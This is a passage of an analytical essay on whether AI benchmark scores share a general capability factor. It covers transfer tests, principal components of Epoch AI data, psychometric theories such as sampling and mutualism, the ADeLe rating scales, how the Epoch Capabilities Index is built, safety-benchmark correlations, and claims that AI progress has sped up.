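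Detecting small effects would require large tests. If two models each score about 50% on a benchmark with 500 questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about three points. Reducing that to one point takes about 5,000 questions. The 1,464 models that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned would be a good starting point. Testing each on the other 23 benchmarks would take 33,672 further evaluations, and only the controls would need new training.

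A failure to transfer would be harder to interpret than a success. Even if general intelligence exists, a student who memorises answers in one subject would not get better at others, and the same is true of a model that practises one kind of question. Convincing evidence against a general factor would need several ways of training an ability, each of which improved performance on new kinds of problems in the same field but not in other fields.

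One experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues comes close to this design. They trained all their models on multiple-choice questions meant to prepare them for MMLU, then tested them on the multiple-choice versions of ARC and HellaSwag. The newer models' lead fell from 12 points to 1.4 on ARC and from 11 to 0.9 on HellaSwag, so the older models must have gained about ten points more than the newer ones on both. The training carried over to benchmarks it was not meant for, but it mainly improved skill with the format, since the older models had already matched the newer ones when there were no lettered options.

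Jin and colleagues' instruction-following experiment, described earlier, used benchmarks that have less in common. Training greatly raised scores on the practised test, but it barely changed general reasoning and improved mathematics only inconsistently. Gains made through a general factor should have improved both reasoning and mathematics. But practising a test's own prompts is the kind of training least likely to raise a general ability, even if one exists.

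## If the factor survives, is it one ability or many abilities trained together?

If gains on different benchmarks correlate within model families, even after we allow for size and the time between releases, that would rule out independent random walks. But we still wouldn't know what causes the correlation, because several very different mechanisms can produce the same correlation matrix. Psychologists have argued about these mechanisms since 1916.

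### Two worlds with the same scores

Epoch AI describes a "deep" world, where one ability drives every score, and a "contingent" world, where developers have to build each ability separately. Greg Burnham, who wrote the post, gives examples of both from the history of AI. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict the next piece of text and then beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

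In the simplest contingent world, models have many separate abilities, and each follows an independent random walk that drifts upwards because developers do some work on every skill for each release. The scores can then have a large first component with positive loadings, just as they would in a deep world, where one ability underlies them all. To tell the two worlds apart, we would have to compare gains between releases instead of scores.

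However, this test stops working if developers put more effort into some releases than others. Suppose a new model's gain on each of ten benchmarks is the sum of effort and luck. The developer spreads its money evenly, so effort is the same for all ten benchmarks in a release, but has a variance of 0.6 across releases. Luck is independent for each benchmark and has a variance of 0.4. The gains on any two benchmarks then correlate at 0.6, and the first component explains 64% of their variance. Mathematically, effort is a general factor, even though improving one skill doesn't improve any other.

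If the factor reflects many abilities trained together, scores should be less correlated, or even negatively correlated, among models trained on the same budget, because money spent on coding cannot also be spent on mathematics. This is hard to test because developers do not publish their spending by skill, and a team that is good at training one skill may also be good at training others, which would raise the correlations.

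### The component that picks out Claude

Burnham's main evidence on this question is the second component in Epoch AI's data. These seven benchmarks have the largest weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
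| VideoMME | Understanding videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Understanding physical scenes in images | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | −0.26 |

These seven account for 81% of the total squared weight. The component contrasts agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps, with vision and advanced mathematics. When Burnham showed the weights to a colleague, the colleague replied, "it's Claude". The five models that score highest on this component are all Claude models from Anthropic: both 2024 versions of Sonnet 3.5, Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The five that score lowest are all from OpenAI: GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini, two versions of GPT-4o, and o4-mini.

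Anthropic has concentrated on agentic coding. If a single ability determined performance in every skill, that work should also have made Claude models exceptional at advanced mathematics, but it did not. Burnham thinks this suggests that training in one skill improves others only to a limited extent, and he counts it as slight evidence for the contingent world. He considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, though he adds that training on such data might still improve other skills.

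The second component is weak evidence for other reasons too. Even its borderline significance depends on treating the models as unrelated, although the models at each end share a developer. PCA finds a component that separates two families even if their differences built up by chance, so the component need not reflect Anthropic's priorities. Filling gaps using the five most similar models may also exaggerate the component, because the models most similar to a Claude model are probably other Claude models.

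The negative weights also don't show that Claude models are bad at mathematics. The first component's weights are all positive, and the second component has to be orthogonal to the first, so some of the second component's weights must be negative. A Claude model can be good at mathematics and still score highly on the second component if it is even better at operating a computer.

A reliable second component would refute the strictest version of the deep world, in which developers can improve only one ability, but it would be compatible with a looser version that has one dominant ability and several minor ones.

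Burnham suggests a better test would be to check whether scores on an unusual benchmark, one that developers have not trained for, correlate with general capability. But outsiders do not know what is unusual for a model, because they have not seen its training data. He also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the top models do badly on them, which would bias the choice of benchmark.

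### Two tests that share 36 elements

Spearman believed he could detect a general factor. If each correlation is the product of the two tests' loadings on one factor, any two columns of the correlation matrix are proportional, apart from the diagonal. He argued that only a general factor would produce this pattern across many tests.

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, produced almost the same pattern with dice. He defined ten "tests", each of which was the total of a particular set of dice. Of the 145 dice, 109 counted in only one test. The other 36 counted in several tests, but never in more than five of the ten. The correlation between two tests is then

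shared dice / √(dice in the first test × dice in the second test).

For example, two tests that use 20 and 21 dice, and share five of them, correlate at 5/√420, or 0.24. Thomson and his students threw the full set 36 times, once for each boy in an imagined class. The results passed Spearman's test, with an average of 1.04 on an index where 1 indicates a general factor. Thomson calculated that it would take more than a thousand boys to distinguish his correlations from those of a real general factor.

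Spearman objected because Thomson had chosen which dice to share so that the pattern would appear. In later versions of the theory, each test draws a random sample of independent elements from everything the mind can do. These elements might be facts, habits or connections in the brain.

Suppose there are 100 elements of equal importance, and two tests each draw 60 of them. On average, 60% of the first test's elements are also in the second, so the tests share 36. Their correlation is therefore about 36/√(60 × 60), or 0.6. It can't be negative, because two sets of 60 out of 100 must share at least 20 elements. A third test that draws only 30 elements shares about 18 with each of the others, so its correlation with each is about 18/√(60 × 30), or 0.42.

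One general factor explains all these correlations. Each test with 60 elements has a loading of √0.6, or 0.77, and the test with 30 has a loading of √0.3, or 0.55. Multiplying any two tests' loadings gives back their correlation of 0.6 or 0.42. Each loading is also the test's correlation with the sum of all 100 elements. The general factor is therefore real, but it is the total of the elements, and nothing in the example raises them all together.

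*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) reviews the objections to this theory. Some very narrow tests load highly on the general factor, although they should need few elements. Some seemingly unrelated tests correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards, two very similar tasks, often correlate only modestly. Brain damage can impair one specific ability and leave the rest intact. Van der Maas and colleagues are not sure how robust these findings are.

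*A Gaggle of g's* makes the more basic objection that if every element can contribute to every test, the elements are just general ability cut into pieces. It also argues that hard problems need many steps in the right order, so something has to coordinate the pieces. Thomson himself warned readers not to conclude that general ability is a fiction. He claimed that the correlations could not settle the question.

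### Abilities that help one another grow

In the sampling theory, tests correlate because they overlap. Even if each test measured a single ability, the scores could still correlate if the abilities had helped one another to develop. A child with a larger vocabulary learns more from reading, for instance, and reading then adds to the vocabulary. This is the idea of mutualism, which van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues proposed in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006). They borrowed the mathematics from models of species that benefit each other:

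dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ.

Here xᵢ is the current level of ability i, aᵢ is its speed of growth, and Kᵢ is the level it would reach without help. Mᵢⱼ is the strength of the help it gets from ability j, and the sum covers all the other abilities. Setting the growth to zero gives the final level:

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

The limits Kᵢ differ from person to person and are independent of one another, so no one starts with a general advantage. Suppose there are ten abilities with equally variable limits, and every Mᵢⱼ is 0.081. Each ability then adds only about 8% of its own level to each of the others, yet their final levels all correlate at 0.6. (If every Mᵢⱼ were above 1/9, the abilities would grow without limit.) Van der Maas and colleagues note that equal interactions imply the same covariance matrix as one factor with equal loadings, so no factor analysis of the final scores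 can tell the two explanations apart.

The psychologist Gilles Gignac objected that the general factor in people is already stable at age three, whereas mutualism should make the correlations between abilities grow throughout childhood. Van der Maas and Kan replied that mutualism does not require such growth. Researchers could observe the development directly in AI models, because developers save copies of a model during training. With enough separate training runs, researchers could check whether benchmark scores correlate more strongly in later copies than in earlier ones. The benchmarks would have to be easy enough for the early copies to score above chance.

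Jin and colleagues' chain, in which general problem-solving influences instruction following and that in turn influences mathematics, is like a one-way version of mutualism.

### The same correlations, different effects of training

Each of these explanations can produce ten tests that all correlate at 0.6, with a first component that explains 64% of the variance. They differ in what happens when a developer trains a model for only one of the tests:

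| Explanation | Why the tests correlate | Gain on another test, as a share of the gain on the trained test |
|---|---|---|
| One ability | Every test depends on it equally | 100% |
| Overlapping elements | Any two tests share about 36 of their 60 elements | 60% |
| Mutualism | Each ability helps the others grow | 23% |
| Separate abilities, varying effort | Developers work on all ten at once | 0% |

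The first figure applies if training works entirely through the one ability, and the second applies if training improves all 60 elements equally. For mutualism, training raises one ability's limit, and the model then keeps learning until all ten abilities stop changing.

A transfer experiment could therefore provide strong evidence against the last explanation, but it could not easily distinguish the first three, because real training also improves skills specific to the trained test. If there is one ability but much of the gain comes from those specific skills, the other tests could gain 60%, 23% or any other share below 100%.

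In the first three explanations, a developer's work on one skill also improves the others. They differ on whether there is a single ability to improve.

### The case for a single cause

Supporters of a causal general factor, g, claim that it affects how each person performs, not just that test scores correlate. In their theory, as described in *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*, a study of a standard intelligence test, a higher level of g improves a person's performance, and the benefit carries over to different tasks. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* reports that g also predicts people's school achievement, job performance, income, health and longevity. One quantity that predicts so much is a simpler explanation than a hundred elements or a network of interactions.

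But prediction alone does not show causation. Van der Maas and colleagues compare mediocre thermometers with an economic index. The thermometers agree because temperature causes all their readings, so a common factor in the readings measures something real. An economic index summarises many conditions without causing them, though it can still help with forecasting. They add that a century of research has produced no agreement on what g is. They accept, however, that one general cause, overlap and mutualism could all contribute to human intelligence.

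The case for a single cause is in some ways stronger for AI models than for people. All of a language model's skills use the same network, and most of its early training has one objective, predicting text. More computing power improves nearly every score. Zhang and colleagues found that perplexity is linked to benchmark scores, which suggests that the single cause could be skill at predicting text.

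Predicting text, though, requires grammar, facts, arithmetic and an understanding of what people want. A model's perplexity could therefore reflect the average of thousands of separate abilities that all improve as the network grows, rather than a single ability.

### Rating the questions instead of comparing the models

Some researchers think factor analysis is the wrong tool for finding a model's abilities. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) object that its results depend on which models are included. The ADeLe Team, the group behind their method, explains that an ability shared by nearly every model creates no differences between them, so it cannot appear as a factor. For example, every leading language model can read English, but if we added a few that could not, reading English might become the largest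 factor even though the other models had not changed.

The team cites the disagreement between studies that found three factors, two components and one factor. This supports their objection less than it seems to, because the choice of rotation and of how many factors to keep explains part of the disagreement. But the objection is sound, and it applies to any claim about how many abilities AI models have.

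Their alternative, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), rates each question on 18 scales, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. Eleven measure cognitive demands, such as logical reasoning or modelling what other people think. Five measure knowledge. The last two measure how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

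Zhou and colleagues wrote a description and three examples for each level, and had GPT-4o apply them to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its agreement with the consensus of five people averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good.

To measure one of a model's abilities, such as knowledge of natural science, the method uses only questions on which no other demand is higher. It fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate at each level of that demand, and the ability is roughly the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of those questions correctly. Adding many copies of the hardest questions would lower that percentage to below 40, but the ability would stay at 4.3. Adding other models to the study would not change the ability either.

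Zhou and colleagues also trained a program for each of 15 models to predict from the ratings whether the model would answer a question correctly. They measured accuracy as the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen question the model got right above a randomly chosen one it got wrong, so guessing gives 0.5. On familiar tasks, the programs and a language model trained on the text of the questions both scored 0.84. On new tasks, the programs did slightly better, at 0.81 against 0.79.

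The supplement to the paper's 2026 version in *Nature* shows how much of this accuracy needs many scales, as Zhou and colleagues repeated the predictions with fewer ratings:

| Ratings used | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Unusualness, time needed and guessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
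| One rating of overall difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

On familiar tasks, a single difficulty rating does much worse than all 19 ratings. But on new benchmarks, the single rating scores 0.20 above guessing, compared with 0.25 for the full set. One number can therefore hold most of the information that carries over to a new benchmark.

### What the scales can and cannot show

Nineteen ratings predict a model's success better than one, but even this is not evidence for 19 abilities. A question can be hard because it needs long reasoning, obscure facts or careful reading. If a model had only one ability, predicting its success would still require ratings for all three.

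The method also depends on choices, though about questions rather than models. When Zhou and colleagues replaced their scales with either of two existing classifications of tasks, accuracy on familiar tasks fell to 0.66, below that of the single difficulty rating. These results suggest that the choice of scales can matter a lot, although the ADeLe Team says the initial choice matters little if researchers then test how well the scales predict. The choice of rater matters less. Ratings from DeepSeek-V3 worked almost as well as those from GPT-4o, and ratings from a much smaller Llama model gave an accuracy of 0.80.

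Other choices affect the ability estimates directly. A question with equally high demands for logic and mathematics counts towards both abilities, so the two estimates will tend to rise together even if the abilities are separate. The curves are also fitted on the assumption that every model would fail at an imaginary level 20, and this assumption carries half the weight in the fit. The strongest models still succeed fairly often at level 5, so their highest ability estimates depend heavily on this assumption.

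Zhou and colleagues, however, found that one model can be stronger than another on some scales and weaker on others, which is hard to explain with a single ability. If there were only one, the stronger model would be stronger on every scale, apart from measurement error. Knowledge depends mostly on model size, and is lower in small and distilled models. Logical and quantitative reasoning improve markedly in models that write out a chain of reasoning before answering, including a distilled model with only 7 billion parameters. Developers can therefore improve reasoning without a matching improvement in knowledge, even if both usually rise from one release to the next.

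## Which uses of a single capability score depend on the answer?

Some uses of a capability score work just as well if the general factor is spurious. A ranking of models from GPT-2 to the present would be much the same whether one ability had improved or fifty. Other uses fail if benchmarks correlate only because of release date.

| Use | What it requires | Would it still work if release date explained the correlations? |
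|---|---|---|
| Ranking models from different years | A good summary | Yes |
| Extrapolating the overall trend | A steady trend | Yes |
| Ranking models released together | Benchmarks that correlate among those models | No |
| Measuring whether progress has sped up | A scale with equal intervals | Yes, given such a scale |
| Judging whether scale will fix a safety problem | Capability itself must raise the safety score | No |
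| Expecting training in one skill to improve the rest | A common cause, or skills that help one another | No |

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models on one scale even if they never took the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the statistical model behind it:

score = σ(α(C − D)).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On a benchmark with a steep slope, a small improvement in capability raises the score a lot.

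Suppose an old model scores 27% on an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Its capability is then −1, because σ(−1) is 0.27. A newer model scores 88% on the same benchmark, which gives it a capability of 2, but only 12% on a harder one. If the harder benchmark also has a slope of 1, its difficulty must be 4. The newest model scores 73% on the harder benchmark, so its capability is 5. That is 6 units above the old model, although the two have no benchmark in common. (If we don't know the harder benchmark's slope, at least two models have to take both tests.)

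Ho and colleagues connected 179 models and 38 benchmarks in this way, using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible total. They estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, without using release dates. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Linking benchmarks in this way relies heavily on the assumption that they measure a single ability. If the easy benchmark tests reading and the harder one tests coding, the 6 units add a gap in reading to a gap in coding. The total can still be a rough measure of overall progress if both skills improve over time, but it doesn't measure either skill.

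The ECI cannot test this assumption, because it gives each model one number whatever the scores look like. Ho and colleagues write that a single number does not fully capture capability, and that they chose it for simplicity. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their predictions account for 81% of the variance on average, but this overstates their accuracy because the same scores helped to determine the capabilities. The errors also differ between developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, while several Claude models score lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. The second component of Epoch AI's PCA shows a similar contrast.

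### Ranking and forecasting

METR, an organisation that tests how well AI models work on their own, measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues used capability scores to predict the logarithm of the time horizon, fitting a line to about 60% of the models and checking it on the rest. The scores accounted for 85% of the variance, compared with a median of 62% for 18 individual benchmarks. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* does the same with Anthropic's own version of the scores, which includes internal benchmarks.

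These predictions need only a good summary of the benchmark scores. A score that combines many benchmarks is less noisy than any one of them, and both the combined score and the time horizon rise over time. The combined score should therefore predict the time horizon well whether or not the benchmark scores have a common cause.

Extrapolating the trend doesn't require a common cause either. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Among non-reasoning models, the best score rose by 6 points a year. Independent random walks with drift could produce equally straight lines, and extrapolating them would work as long as the drift continued.

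The index is less useful for choosing between the best current models. In the same data, Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7, but both have 90% intervals of about three points either way. Larger differences are clearer. GPT-5.5 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5 came out five days apart in April 2026, but their scores differ by 19 points, more than a year's progress at the frontier, so release date cannot account for all the variation in the index.

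A buyer who cares about one skill should look at scores for that skill. Epoch AI also publishes indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For example, a model with a general score of 155 might have a mathematics score of 160, meaning its mathematics results are typical of a model with a general score of 160.

### Four abilities instead of one

In 2026, researchers extended the index to four abilities and added human test-takers, from average people to committees of experts. Each benchmark gives a positive weight to each ability, and the weighted sum replaces the single capability in the logistic curve. The researchers named the abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most:

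- fluid intelligence, for abstract puzzles;
- scientific knowledge and reasoning;
- agentic capabilities, for long tasks;
- legacy QA, for older question-answering tests.

The four-ability version predicted left-out scores far better than a single ability did, by about 1,000 ± 33, apparently in units of log-probability. Some of the improvement must come from including people, so it doesn't mean that AI models alone need four dimensions. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science, while many AI models do the reverse, so no single ranking can fit both groups. The researchers also counted each reasoning setting of a model as a separate test-taker, so a left-out score often had a near-copy elsewhere in the table.

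Only 6% of the cells had scores, which was too few to determine the abilities on their own. Repeated runs produced two different sets of axes until the researchers added two assumptions. One was that experts are at least as good as less skilled people at everything. The other was that each release in a model family probably improves on the last, and by more if more time passed between them. The second assumption is a sensible way to compensate for missing scores, but it makes the abilities tend to rise together, so a correlation between them would be weak evidence for a general factor.

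The extra axes matter most for comparisons with people. The leading AI models score above every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but in most runs they outscore only the less skilled groups on fluid intelligence. Whether AI has reached "human level" on a single scale therefore depends on the mix of benchmarks.

### Do safety benchmarks just measure capability?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the first principal component to check whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability. They ran PCA on the rank correlations between 14 capability benchmarks, separately for 24 base models and 22 chat models. The first component explained 72% of the variance for base models and 71% for chat models. Models' scores on this component, which they call capabilities scores, had a correlation of 0.96 with the logarithm of training compute in both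 groups.

They then correlated this score with results on safety benchmarks, where a positive correlation means more capable models appear safer. Among chat models, the correlation was 0.80 for ETHICS, a test of moral understanding, and 0.83 for TruthfulQA. It was −0.73 for a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Ren and colleagues recommend putting more effort into safety benchmarks with low correlations, because they expect general progress to leave those problems unsolved. They also recommend developing training methods that make safety improve with capability.

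A high correlation shows that a safety benchmark ranks current models much as capability tests do, but not that making models more capable will make them safer. Critics have objected that later models may be more capable and also have had more safety training, so capability and safety could rise together without affecting each other.

Here is an invented example with one model a year:

| Year | Capability | Safety | Capability minus its trend | Safety minus its trend |
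|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 40 | +4 | −4 |
| 2 | 38 | 60 | −2 | +8 |
| 3 | 46 | 60 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | 58 | 60 | −2 | −8 |
| 5 | 74 | 80 | +4 | +4 |

Capability and safety correlate at 0.87, but their deviations from the trend don't correlate. Neither do their yearly gains, which are 4, 8, 12 and 16 points for capability and 20, 0, 0 and 20 for safety. If the safety gains came from separate safety training, a developer who stopped that training because of the 0.87 correlation could see safety stop improving.

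A *Safetywashing* co-author replied that the correlations do not establish causation and may not hold in more capable models or with new safety techniques. The co-author defended the correlations as a practical starting point for finding out which safety problems will persist with scale, and thought the method makes most sense within one class of models, or even one family.

The objection is weaker for this dataset than for the invented example. The models came out within about a year of each other but range from 0.5 to 180 billion parameters, so size probably matters more than date. Base models have also had little or no deliberate safety training, yet among them the capabilities score correlates at 0.90 with one measure of avoiding social bias. The objection applies more to chat models. On a test of refusing to help with cyberattacks, the correlation with capabilities is −0.25 for base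 models and 0.55 for chat models, so the correlation depends heavily on how developers train their models. The sample includes seven sizes of Qwen1.5 chat models, which would allow a small check within one model family.

### Has progress sped up?

Epoch AI says the ECI scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, and a steeper trend means faster progress. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has meaningful intervals of this kind. If one student gets 6 out of 10 in a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but not 50% better.

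The ECI's intervals come from the assumption that every benchmark follows a logistic curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit, and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. If we replaced every capability C with C³ and redrew each benchmark's curve to match, the predicted scores and the order of the models would stay the same, but the gaps between models would change. The logistic assumption is the only reason to prefer one set of gaps over another, and real benchmarks follow the curve only roughly. This problem would remain even if a single ability caused all the scores.

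The answer matters for claims that AI progress has accelerated. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the best ECI score became 90% faster in April 2024. It describes the change as consistent with a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. Lewis suggests that both results may come from the same measurement problem.

In the ECI, benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, on average. The index estimates these slopes, so in principle it allows for the difference, but the estimates depend on the logistic assumption and on a penalty in the fitting procedure that shrinks the slopes. If a benchmark's true slope is 1.5 and the estimate is 1, a model that improves by one unit appears to improve by 1.5. Steady progress would then appear to speed up by 50% as the new benchmarks replaced the old ones. Many of the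 new benchmarks also test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, at which reasoning models are especially good.

METR's test combines short tasks with longer ones, and the longer tasks probably separate models more sharply. If one model succeeds at 90% of single steps and another at 95%, and the steps are independent, they will complete about 35% and 60% of ten-step tasks. Lewis finds that METR's raw scores start to rise faster at about the point where models master the short tasks, so the two accelerations may not be independent evidence.

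Lewis admits that the case is far from conclusive. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration in three of four measures. The exception was WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions, and notes that only about a year of data predates reasoning models. Lewis points out that WeirdML is a single benchmark with a shallow slope, so a switch to steeper benchmarks could not create a false acceleration in its scores. Both explanations fit the WeirdML result, and refitting the ECI using only benchmarks with similar slopes would help to decide between them.

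The method for detecting accelerations can also give false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, the method flagged an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

Companies already use these trends in safety decisions. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026) includes an internal version of the ECI. *Overview*, a summary of the card, reports that the trend became between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep, depending on the breakpoint. Anthropic considered this when judging whether the model could automate AI research, and attributed the change to advances by human researchers. If unequal intervals in the score caused part of the change, the real acceleration was smaller.

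Measuring progress in computing power is one way to avoid the problem, because computing power has real units. Showing that a new model matches an old one with a sixth of the training compute requires only a reliable ranking. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. But their method assumes that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. They estimated the slope from three families of Llama models, and the yearly reduction ranges from fourfold to twentyfold depending on the family. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* suggests tracking specific milestones instead of combining everything into one number.

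### When a common cause matters

Correlated scores do not show that training in mathematics would improve coding, as the previous section explained. The same problem arises when someone uses a low general score to rule out a dangerous ability such as hacking, so the score is no substitute for testing that ability directly. If a new model has much the same training as its predecessors, its general score may predict its hacking ability well even if hacking is separate from general capability. But the prediction could fail badly for a model trained mainly for hacking. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models can have low ECI scores despite being very capable in their own field.

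### What to report with a single score

A published capability score, or a claim that one component explains most of the variance, should come with four pieces of information.

Readers need to know how many models and developers the data include, the range of model sizes, and whether the models are base models, chat models or both. Mixing these groups can change the size of a correlation or even its sign.

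The report should give the first and last release dates, because a shared trend contributes more to the correlations over five years than over six months.

**The result after detrending** should include the average correlation between benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance, and the share of each benchmark's variance that release date explains.

Within a model family, the most useful figure is the average correlation between changes in different benchmark scores from one model to its successor, adjusted for the time between releases and reported with the number of model pairs.
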